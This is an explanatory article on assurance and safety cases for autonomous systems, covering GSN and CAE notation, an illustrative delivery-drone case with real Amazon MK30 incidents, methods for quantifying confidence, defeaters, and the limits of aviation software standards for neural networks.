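# Assurance cases for trust, privacy and security in autonomous and intelligent systems

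## What is an assurance case, and why does autonomy make one hard to write?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers write one when somebody has to decide whether to let a system into use, as an aviation authority does for a new aircraft or a nuclear regulator does for a reactor design. If the property is safety, the document is called a safety case, and security and privacy cases work the same way. The main claim is that the system has the property. The argument connects that claim to the evidence, which consists of test results, analyses and records, usually through several layers of narrower claims.

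Published definitions differ over how strong the argument has to be. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a British club of safety engineers, requires an argument that is "reasoned and compelling". The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), requires one that is "convincing and sound", and a note defines "sound" in the logician's sense, that the conclusion follows necessarily and every premise is true. Almost no argument about a real machine meets that test, and the same standard lists sources of uncertainty that include the inference between claims and the trustworthiness of the evidence. Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) more realistically describes these arguments as inductive, meaning that the premises strongly suggest the conclusion without proving it. Reviewers therefore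 look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases developed in industries where one accident can kill dozens of people. British nuclear engineers began writing them after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. The wider idea dates from 1972, when a committee under Lord Robens reviewed British health and safety law. Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry.

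Rushby describes how a series of disasters then moved governments in the same direction. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. After a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community required hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. It is hard to know how much of that decline was due to safety cases themselves, because no platforms stayed under the old rules for comparison.

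The early cases were long prose narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for its emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the goals. Readers still struggled to find the argument. In 1995 three researchers from the University of York complained that they had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to work out what the argument was.

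York's remedy was the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from the early 1990s and lays the argument out as a diagram. The London firm Adelard developed a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both borrow from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people argue when they cannot offer proofs.

### A small case for a delivery drone

Delivery drones are a convenient example because they are fairly simple and will soon be common. As of August, Amazon was extending its drone delivery service to nearly 500 US cities (Gunn, 2026, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities*). Part 108, the federal rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight, was still under review in early December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

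The case below is invented, but its limits on height, range and load come from Amazon's MK30 drone. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the MK30 carries up to 5 pounds, flies no higher than 400 feet and serves addresses within about 7.5 miles.

| GSN element | Drawn as | Text in the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The drone is acceptably safe for people on the ground |
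| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | Daylight flights below 400 feet, within 7.5 miles of base, with up to 5 pounds of cargo, in light rain at worst |
| Context C2 | Box with rounded ends | Definition of "acceptably safe": the operator's target for injuries per flight hour |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked A | The hazard analysis has found every credible hazard |
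| Justification J1 | Oval marked J | The regulator accepts hazard-by-hazard arguments |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | The drone never cuts propeller power in the air |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Results of height-sensor tests in rain and dust |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The drone stays clear of obstacles |
| Assumption A2 | Oval marked A | The obstacle map is complete at the time of each flight |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Route surveys and flight-test records |
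| Goal G4 | Rectangle | After a fault, the drone lands clear of people |
| Solution Sn3 | Circle | Results of test landings with simulated failures |

In GSN, a claim is called a goal, and each goal must be a single sentence that could be true or false, so "Height sensing" would not qualify. The two contexts define what G1 means and where it applies. They also apply to everything beneath G1, so nothing lower in the diagram may contradict them. The strategy explains how G2, G3 and G4 together support G1. The author asserts that the three together are enough, and if any one of them fails, the step no longer supports G1.

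An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Like a context, it applies to the whole argument below the point where it attaches. G1 depends heavily on A1, because if the hazard analysis missed something, G2 to G4 could all be true and G1 still false. This case has such a gap, since the MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet and no subclaim covers a parcel landing on somebody. A justification gives the author's reason for a choice. Unlike an assumption, it applies only to the element beside it, and the claim means the same without it.

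Solutions are references to evidence and contain no claims, so they are written as phrases instead of sentences. Lines with solid arrowheads ("SupportedBy") run from a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads ("InContextOf") run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not developed the argument there. If the operator had not yet studied hijacking, it could add a goal G5, "No attacker can take control of the drone", with a diamond beneath it.

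SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram does let a reader point to the specific box they object to. For example, a reader could object to the evidence for rain. Amazon says its engineers ran motors under water and sprayed the drone from several angles and at several pressures. Those are sensible tests of the motors and airframe, but G2 depends on the drone measuring its height correctly, and a motor surviving water is not evidence of that.

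The distinction mattered in December 2024, when two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. In both cases, the software had registered a landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gave the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, in a record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. It is less clear whether rain played a part. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that the update had made the drone's lidar (laser ranging) sensors more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area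 that day.

CAE diagrams hold much the same content as GSN ones, with different shapes and the arrows reversed. More importantly, CAE puts more emphasis on the reasoning behind each step. GSN authors often connect a goal straight to its subgoals and leave out the strategy when they think it obvious. Rushby considers this risky because two readers may fill in different reasons. CAE requires a written justification for every step from subclaims to a claim, together with a "side-warrant", a condition that has to hold for the step to work.

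The condition is needed because a whole does not always share the properties of its parts. A program raises no runtime errors if none of its components does, but an aeroplane can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Sometimes the subclaims have to differ from one another. For example, a system responds within 10 milliseconds if its three stages take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and passing data between them takes no more than the remaining 1. Adelard has catalogued the common moves. An author can split a claim by component, operating mode or property, replace a vague claim with a measurable one (as C2 does for "acceptably safe"), or carry a claim over from one system to another that is close enough to count as equivalent.

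### Arguing for an outcome, or following the steps

Much safety-critical software reaches the market without an assurance case. Its developers instead produce records to show that they complied with a standards body's list of objectives. The main list for airliner software is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. It sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Seven of them concern whether the software's high-level requirements faithfully represent what the wider system needs, but DO-178C gives no reason for choosing those seven. When Rushby tried to reconstruct the missing argument, he found that the central claim needed only the software requirements to include everything the system needs and nothing it does not. Several of the other objectives, such as making the requirements verifiable, made more sense as ways to raise confidence that this had been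 checked well.

The number of objectives that apply depends on the design assurance level (DAL), a grade of development rigour that runs from A, where a failure may be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In airliner regulation, a catastrophic failure is one that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Such failures must be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type. Under DO-178B, the 1993 version of the guidelines, Level A software had to meet 66 objectives, Level B 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28, and people outside the development team had to carry out some of them. The scheme is awkward to apply to a delivery drone because nobody is aboard, so the severity of a crash depends on what is underneath.

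Compliance has a very good record in aviation. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out. For G2, a compliant developer can show that it wrote, reviewed and tested every requirement of the height-sensing software, but the drone may still cut its power in mid-air if one of those requirements was wrong. An author who has to defend G2 itself must also argue that the requirements are right. Standards are also based on experience with earlier machines, so they help least when the machine is new. They can encourage box-ticking too, which the shift to safety cases aimed to end.

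Standards also have an advantage over assurance cases, because many experts scrutinise a standard over many years. A custom-made assurance case may be read only by its developers and one regulator, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Rushby recommends building cases from templates that a whole community has examined closely.

In practice the two approaches mix. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes confidence in how a team built a product from confidence in the product itself, and calls for an assurance case to draw on both. Compliance records then become one kind of evidence. DO-178C lists an assurance case as one way to justify a method that its objectives do not cover.

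### Autonomy, security, privacy and trust

*Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) is a useful overview of the research. It covers safety, security and reliability, then governance, trust, ethics and privacy, then ways of checking that a system operates correctly (mathematical proof, exhaustive search through a model of the system, testing, and monitoring in use), and finally certification. The abstract describes assuring the safety, privacy and security of autonomous systems as "still a huge challenge", and notes that autonomous cars have had accidents after millions of miles of testing.

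By one definition, an autonomous system makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. An automated machine follows a fixed sequence of steps, while an autonomous one, according to Dstl, can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A drone flying a stored route is automated, but the MK30 drone becomes autonomous when something goes wrong and it scans the ground for a clear place to land.

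Rouff and Watkins report that there is no firm agreement on where autonomy begins. Sheridan and Verplank's well-known 1978 scale has ten levels. At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it warns the operator in time for the operator to stop it. At level 7 it does the job and reports afterwards, and Rouff and Watkins suggest that one could reasonably call a machine autonomous from this level up. The difference between levels 6 and 7 is large for an assurance case, because at level 7 its author can no longer argue that a person would have stepped in.

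Security usually combines three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the system's information, integrity means that only they can alter it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. For the drone, these might become the claims that no outsider can read customers' addresses, that no outsider can change a flight plan, and that jamming the radio link cannot stop the drone from landing safely. Unlike G2 and G3, all three claims have to hold against somebody who is trying to make them false.

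Privacy concerns what a system does with information about people and how far it intrudes on them. People often confuse it with confidentiality, but an operator that keeps its camera footage safe from every hacker still violates privacy if it mines the footage to see who owns a swimming pool. A privacy claim might read: "The operator deletes all images of people within an hour of landing and uses them only to land." Deleting images doesn't address physical intrusion, though. According to FLYING, some residents of College Station, Texas, where Amazon's drones used to fly, described the MK30 drone as an "invasion of our personal space".

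A system is trustworthy if it does what its developers claim. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on it. Most assurance cases are about trustworthiness, and a claim about trust also needs evidence about how people behave. An example is the claim that "remote supervisors take over when the drone's obstacle warning fails, and otherwise leave it alone." The author would have to watch supervisors at work to support it. People can trust a system more than its trustworthiness justifies. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes of cars using BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation.

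### What autonomy breaks

In conventional software, engineers split a broad requirement into smaller ones until each is precise enough to test. They then use the test results to argue that the smaller requirements are met, and therefore that the broad one is too. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data, so it lacks the intermediate requirements that would connect the test results to the broad claim.

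Suppose the drone in G4 uses a network to detect people in camera images. Nobody has written down what a person looks like from above. The developers have collected labelled pictures, which Dstl says partly take the place of requirements. Their evidence is the network's score on pictures they held back from training. To support the claim that "the drone lands clear of people", they must argue that these pictures resemble the gardens where the drone will land, since badly chosen pictures can make the score too high or too low. The network may also have learned patterns that nobody intended. If everyone in the training pictures is standing, it may be worse at detecting someone lying on a lawn.

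The operating environment also makes an assurance case hard to write. Developers limit their claims to an operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for and is claimed to work in. GSN records this domain as a context, and C1 is a small example. The author doesn't have to argue about conditions outside the domain, such as blizzards, but the domain can't list everything that might turn up within its limits. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of US workshops, that the environments where autonomous systems operate have no clear boundaries and can change abruptly.

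Assumption A2 of the drone case, that the obstacle map is complete, has already failed in practice. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that two drones had struck the boom of a crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. Workers had put the crane up between 7:30 and 8:00 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. A map that was correct before the crane went up was therefore wrong by the time the drones arrived. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones or their technology, but it added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, DroneDJ reported. In GSN terms, Amazon was defending its evidence about the drones while correcting an assumption about their surroundings.

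Driverless cars pose the same difficulty. According to TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi business, recalled the software in 105 vehicles after one struggled in heavy smoke near a fire, and the new version can detect smoke.

Safety arguments for older machines often rely, sometimes implicitly, on a pilot or driver noticing that something is wrong. Rouff and Watkins point out that an autonomous system may have nobody to do this, so it has to detect failed hardware and bad sensor readings itself. The drone crashes at Pendleton and Tolleson suggest a further problem, because in each case a second drone repeated the first one's accident before anyone stopped it. Drones with identical software are likely to make identical mistakes, so anyone writing an assurance case who treats their failures as independent, and multiplies the two small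 probabilities, will greatly underestimate the risk that both fail. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association similarly told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

The drone is designed to land itself after a fault instead of relying on a watchful pilot, and there is some evidence that this works. In November 2025 an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden, damaged its propellers and came down without hurting anyone. That one flight is evidence against G3 and for G4.

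Autonomous systems also change after approval. They get frequent software updates, and each one may mean the old evidence no longer applies. The author can argue that the new version is equivalent to the old one for the purpose at hand, an argument listed in Adelard's catalogue. Pendleton shows how this can go wrong, since the update itself introduced the false altitude. Dstl advises testing again after any change to data, algorithm or hardware. That becomes a heavy burden for a company like Waymo, whose December 2025 recall covered the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB.

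ISO/IEC/IEEE therefore require developers to maintain an assurance case throughout the system's life and to revisit it when the design, use or surroundings change. Changes in the surroundings are the easiest to overlook because they can happen without anyone modifying the system. After Amazon began flying drones in the Arizona desert, it discovered that dust might be interfering with their altitude sensors. It stopped commercial deliveries in January 2025 to deal with the problem and resumed them in April.

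## When does an assurance argument justify confidence?

Even if the drone's operator submits a complete assurance case, the regulator still has to decide whether to believe it. Rushby suggests judging the bottom of the argument differently from the rest. At the bottom, the reviewer has to decide whether the evidence shows that a claim about the real world is true, which is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge. Higher up, claims rest only on other claims, so the reviewer can use logic to check whether a claim must be true if all its subclaims are.

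This approach requires each step in the argument to rest on either evidence or subclaims, not both. An author can always separate the two by adding a claim. Once the evidence for a claim at the bottom of the argument passes an agreed threshold, reviewers treat that claim as fact and stop weighing it.

### Weighing evidence

It seems natural to ask how probable a claim is once the evidence is in. But a claim that looked probable beforehand will still look probable after a worthless test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. They compare P(E | C), the chance of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, with P(E | not C), the chance of seeing it if C is false. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

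[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Evidence scores close to 1 if it would be very unlikely unless the claim were true. It scores 0 if it is equally likely either way, and below 0 if it counts against the claim.

The underwater motor tests score 0 for G2, the claim that the drone never cuts propeller power in the air, because they provide no evidence about height sensing. If tests of the height sensors in rain and dust would pass 95% of the time when the sensing was sound and 20% of the time when it was not, they would score 0.75/1.15, or about 0.65. These percentages are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers here. They think "low", "medium" and "high" will usually do, because the benefit comes from having to imagine that the claim is false.

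Their example is a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed. If developers checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of a system and the requirements have since changed, those checks are not evidence that it is correct for the changed requirements. The Pendleton crashes followed a software update, so the same objection would apply to any height-sensor tests done before the update.

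It also helps to separate what a test measured from what the result means, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) does in two steps. For the drone, the measured claim might be that the sensors passed 200 tests in rain, and the useful claim that the drone measures its height correctly in rain. Most of the doubt is in inferring the second claim from the first.

### Should every step be deductive?

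Rushby wants every step above the evidence to be deductive, meaning that the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. He starts from an ordinary inductive step, such as "G2, G3 and G4 suggest G1". If the step is any good, there must be some missing statement that would turn "suggest" into "imply". An author who knows what the statement is should put it in the case. Otherwise, nobody can say how big the gap is, and authors tend to add extra claims as a precaution, which makes the document longer without anyone being able to say how much they help.

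For the drone, the missing statement is that G2, G3 and G4 between them cover every hazard, which the falling parcels already disprove.

Deductive steps are also easier to review, because a reviewer can check each step on its own. An inductive step leaves a gap between its premises and its conclusion, and the reviewer has to hope that something elsewhere in the case fills it.

Rushby reports a good reply from defenders of inductive steps. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that even scientific laws have unstated conditions. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and nobody can list every exception. So, they argue, an honest author should admit that every step is inductive. Rushby grants that there may always be unknown conditions, but he thinks admitting this is useless because nobody can act on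 an unspecified doubt. An author who calls the step deductive gives reviewers a definite statement to attack.

Another, more practical reply is that subclaims strong enough to guarantee the conclusion may be hard to support, so modest subclaims with excellent evidence could be better, even if they fall slightly short of guaranteeing it. Rushby considers both options unsatisfactory and says that engineers who can't find a better argument should change the design.

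The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because making a step deductive only moves the doubt into a claim that somebody then has to support, where reviewers are more likely to notice it. Rushby himself called the proposal radical in 2015 and did not know whether it would work in practice. In more recent work, he and Bloomfield prefer deductive steps but allow exceptions.

### Assurance 2.0

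Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, and Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard, built these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. It keeps the tree of claims but limits authors to five kinds of step. Four of them (decomposition, substitution, concretion and calculation) come from Adelard's catalogue, and the fifth attaches evidence. Any step can have a side claim, much like CAE's side-warrant, and that claim needs support too. Early in a project, an author can use a side claim to mark that something is missing, and the claim stays visibly unsupported until somebody fills the gap.

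Authors must also search for defeaters and record how they resolved each one. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim, for example because the tests used an old version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, as the Pendleton crashes were for G2. For each defeater, authors have to show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk.

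Bloomfield and Rushby improve a claim that looks fine at first by asking whether the same evidence could appear if the claim were false. A developer reports that a system "passed N tests" and infers that it is reliable. An unreliable system would also pass N tests eventually, if nobody counted the failures along the way. The developer therefore has to claim N successes in a row and no other failures, and show that the records support this.

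An assurance case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that its reviewers have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This standard is demanding, and part of it can't be checked directly because it concerns doubts that nobody has had yet. The best available evidence for that part is that capable people searched hard for such doubts. In the Tolleson crash, the relevant defeater was the possibility that somebody would put up a crane after the survey, which is easy to think of in hindsight.

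### Putting numbers on confidence

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Without independence, the reviewers can be sure only that this probability is at least 0.50. It is lowest when no two subclaims can be false together, because the ten 0.05 chances of error then add up to 0.50.

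This arithmetic gives large cases low confidence. With 100 subclaims at 0.99 each, multiplying gives 0.37 and summing the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. One weak claim also has a large effect. Ten subclaims at 0.99 give about 0.90 by either method, but if confidence in one of them drops to 0.5, the results fall to 0.46 and 0.41. These figures are for the probability that every claim in the argument is true, and a drone could well be safe even if a claim about it is false.

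In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, stopped recommending either calculation for general use. Both ignore the reason why a claim has several subclaims. The new method starts from that reason, and it matters a great deal. Here are the results for two subclaims held with confidence 0.95 and 0.90:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
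|---|---|---|
| Both must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.855 |
| Both must hold, and any link between them is unknown | Subtract the summed doubts from 1 | At least 0.85 |
| Each covers a separate half of the risk | Take the average | 0.925 |
| The weaker one covers only ground that the stronger one already covers | Take the higher | 0.95 |
| They are independent checks for the same problem | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.995 |

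Multiplying confidences is still right for a chain of events. To land safely after a fault, for instance, the drone must notice the fault, find clear ground and then reach it.

The authors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim. In their example, testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) both look for unreachable code, and together they give 0.995. With 90% confidence in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, the final figure is just under 0.90. This looks too low, because testing alone gave 0.95, and adding a second check should not reduce confidence in the first, even if the second turns out to be redundant.

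Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence and showed that all of them can produce implausible results. When they cut confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9% to 0.01% in one of them, confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach that calculation, because reviewers check the logic first and would reject an argument with such a poor hazard list.

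That deals with the extreme examples, but moderate weaknesses can still get through. If there are 20 equally important hazards, with 99% confidence that the drone handles each of 19 and 70% confidence that it handles the last, the average is 97.6%, which hides the one hazard that needs attention. Reviewers should look at the individual figures as well as the average.

Bloomfield and Rushby see numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and to decide where more effort would help, for example when a component at a lower DAL needs less assurance. They give one example in favor of using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low, while engineers had serious worries about the rubber seals in cold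 weather.

Other researchers have looked for a middle course. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, replace probabilities with graded verbal judgements. According to *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), the suggested scale has nine levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) instead splits each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which distinguishes ignorance from mixed evidence. In its worked example, lowering belief in a single assumption reduces confidence in the top claim. A sensible method should treat the drone's assumption A1, that the hazard analysis found every hazard, in the same way.

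### What testing can add

Suppose the operator wants to claim that the drone's height sensing fails less than once in 1,000 landings. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability of n landings without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 2,995 landings. After that many landings without a failure, the operator can make the claim with 95% confidence, provided the landings are independent and resemble real use.

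Airliners have a much harder target, about one critical failure in a billion hours. The same calculation requires around 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper uses a looser standard, based on the fact that if nothing else is known about a system, n hours without failure give only about a 50% chance of another n. That standard still requires 115,000 years of operation without failure.

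Since regulators do certify airliners, the confidence must come partly from somewhere else. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it comes from what engineers know about the design before the tests begin. Let p be their confidence that the system has no critical faults, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one demand if it does have some. The chance of surviving n demands is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

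The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. Since q is unknown, Conservative Bayesian Inference uses the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. With p at 0.9, a system that has survived m demands has at least a 93% chance of surviving another 10m. If the engineers had instead started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the same record would give a chance of about 9%.

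A new airliner can therefore build up its record gradually. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months. If they fly without a critical failure, that experience supports confidence in a larger fleet for a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start the process. On an SRI web page, Rushby calls this account the best available explanation of how assurance actually works.

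The conclusion depends on p, though, which is a judgement, and on what counts as a fault. Rushby discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally required two conditions to trigger MCAS but later removed one, so a single faulty sensor could set it off in routine flight. Two airliners crashed. As far as Rushby knows, the software did exactly what its requirements specified, so an engineer could have had good reason for great confidence in the code and still been wrong to think the aircraft was safe.

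Developers of driverless cars log enormous numbers of miles, but the usual ways of gaining confidence in a design do not work well on learned components. Rushby suggests a target of 5 fatal accidents per billion miles, about half the rate for human drivers in the US. Without prior confidence in the design, developers would need about 600 million miles with no fatal accident to be 95% confident that a car meets that target.

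### When authors argue for what they already believe

All of these figures depend on people's judgement, and the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. The main criticism of the approach is therefore that it is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook objections.

In the best-known failure of a safety case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod exploded in mid-air in 2006, killing everyone on board. Rushby recounts that the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that safety cases were often "compliance-only exercises" that provided only "paper safety". Haddon-Cave wanted them to be more proportionate and relevant, and proposed renaming them "Risk Cases".

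Rushby thinks the Nimrod case involved something worse than bias, essentially a failure to disclose known hazards. Looking harder for defeaters will not help if somebody leaves out the ones already found. Rushby's own proposals make the large assumption that managers prevent this kind of malpractice.

Independent review is the obvious remedy for honest mistakes because outsiders are good at criticising other people's arguments, but they often lack time and knowledge of the system. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control system whose safety case ran to more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up commenting on the presentation rather than the reasoning.

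*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) proposes another remedy, which is to make doubt part of the method. Eliminative argument goes back to Francis Bacon, who held in 1620 that a theory becomes more credible as people rule out reasons to doubt it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes how John Goodenough and colleagues turned this idea into a score. If the author has found ten defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, and resolved eight, the score is 8|10.

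Rushby supports searching for defeaters but distrusts scoring an argument by how many have been resolved. An author could raise the score from 8|10 to 98|100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial defeaters, while the same two serious problems remained open. The author also cannot know that the list of defeaters is complete. Rushby would keep the positive argument at the centre, because the best objections come from asking how the system is supposed to stay safe.

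A bolder option is for a second team to write a "countercase" arguing that the system is unsafe. That team needs only one strong defeater, much as an attacker needs only one vulnerability.

Reviewers could also learn from defeaters found in other projects. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Their card has sections for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the project team responded. This should help whoever revises the case while the system is in operation. The researchers have published two detailed examples and twelve further cards from seven systems.

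One example is a small drone that combines radar, cameras and position signals to avoid other aircraft. Its developers assumed that several sensors would provide redundancy. According to the card, however, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card treats a delay of more than 1.5 seconds as a breach of a 2-second limit. This seems inconsistent, but a reviewer can question it because the card includes the figures.

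Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards with users. They also warn of "defeater hacking", where authors choose easy defeaters to make a case look robust. A standard card makes this easier to spot, but authors can still omit the most serious defeater.

### Do the methods help reviewers?

Ideally, researchers would test whether decisions made with an assurance case turn out better than those made without one. The studies that Rushby and others discuss mostly test something easier. Leonard Adelman and colleagues had people use Toulmin's scheme, the precursor of GSN and CAE, to judge the arguments in two made-up magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and Rushby notes that the task was not much like reviewing an assurance case.

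Surveys and interviews have found little enthusiasm for numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber's participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. Such studies can show what engineers do and like, but not whether a regulator who reads an assurance case makes fewer mistakes.

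Language models might ease the shortage of reviewers. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each review four human-written assurance cases against four criteria: whether the argument was understandable, followed GSN's rules, expressed enough, and withstood criticism. The researchers tried three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

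The study does not report accuracy because there was no public set of correct reviews to compare against. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, after agreeing guidelines with a colleague. Ratings were much better when the prompts took the models through the review step by step. Average informativeness scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 with these prompts, compared with 2.65 to 3.65 with the plain prompt.

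DeepSeek-R1 did best overall of the four models. For example, it flagged a claim in an infusion pump's safety case that the pump prevented overdoses, which had no evidence to support it. Flagging this was useful but fairly easy, since GSN has a symbol for this kind of gap. All four models sometimes made things up, including references to parts of the argument that did not exist.

The four models also differed in how they rated the quality of the cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. These values slightly overstate the problem, because kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, and most of the average scores were around 3. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do much better. To find out, researchers would need assurance cases with known flaws,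 so that they could count how many of those flaws each model finds and how many it reports that don't exist.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyber attacks, and needed probabilities for its lowest-level claims. Normally a panel of experts would supply these by the Delphi method, in which they give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The team used language models instead of experts. It argues that this makes the process reproducible and potentially more transparent, and recommends further investigation. It is less clear that the probabilities are accurate, because models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so close agreement among them could be misleading.

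## What evidence do aviation regulators ask for?

Regulators usually approve airliner software by checking that it complies with standards, rather than by reading an assurance case. The main standards are DO-178C for software, ARP4754 for the system around it, and ARP4761 for safety analysis. All three depend on a chain of increasingly detailed requirements, which a neural network lacks, so regulators in Europe and the United States are working out what else to ask for.

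### Where the software standards stop working

In ordinary software, a reviewer can check which requirement each line of code serves. If a line serves none, either it shouldn't be there or a requirement is missing. Reviewers can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can match a particular weight to a requirement such as "detect people who are lying down".

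Testing has a similar problem. Testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a branch never runs, they have either missed a test or found code that no requirement calls for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The drone's operator could reach full coverage by testing its person detector on one picture of an empty lawn.

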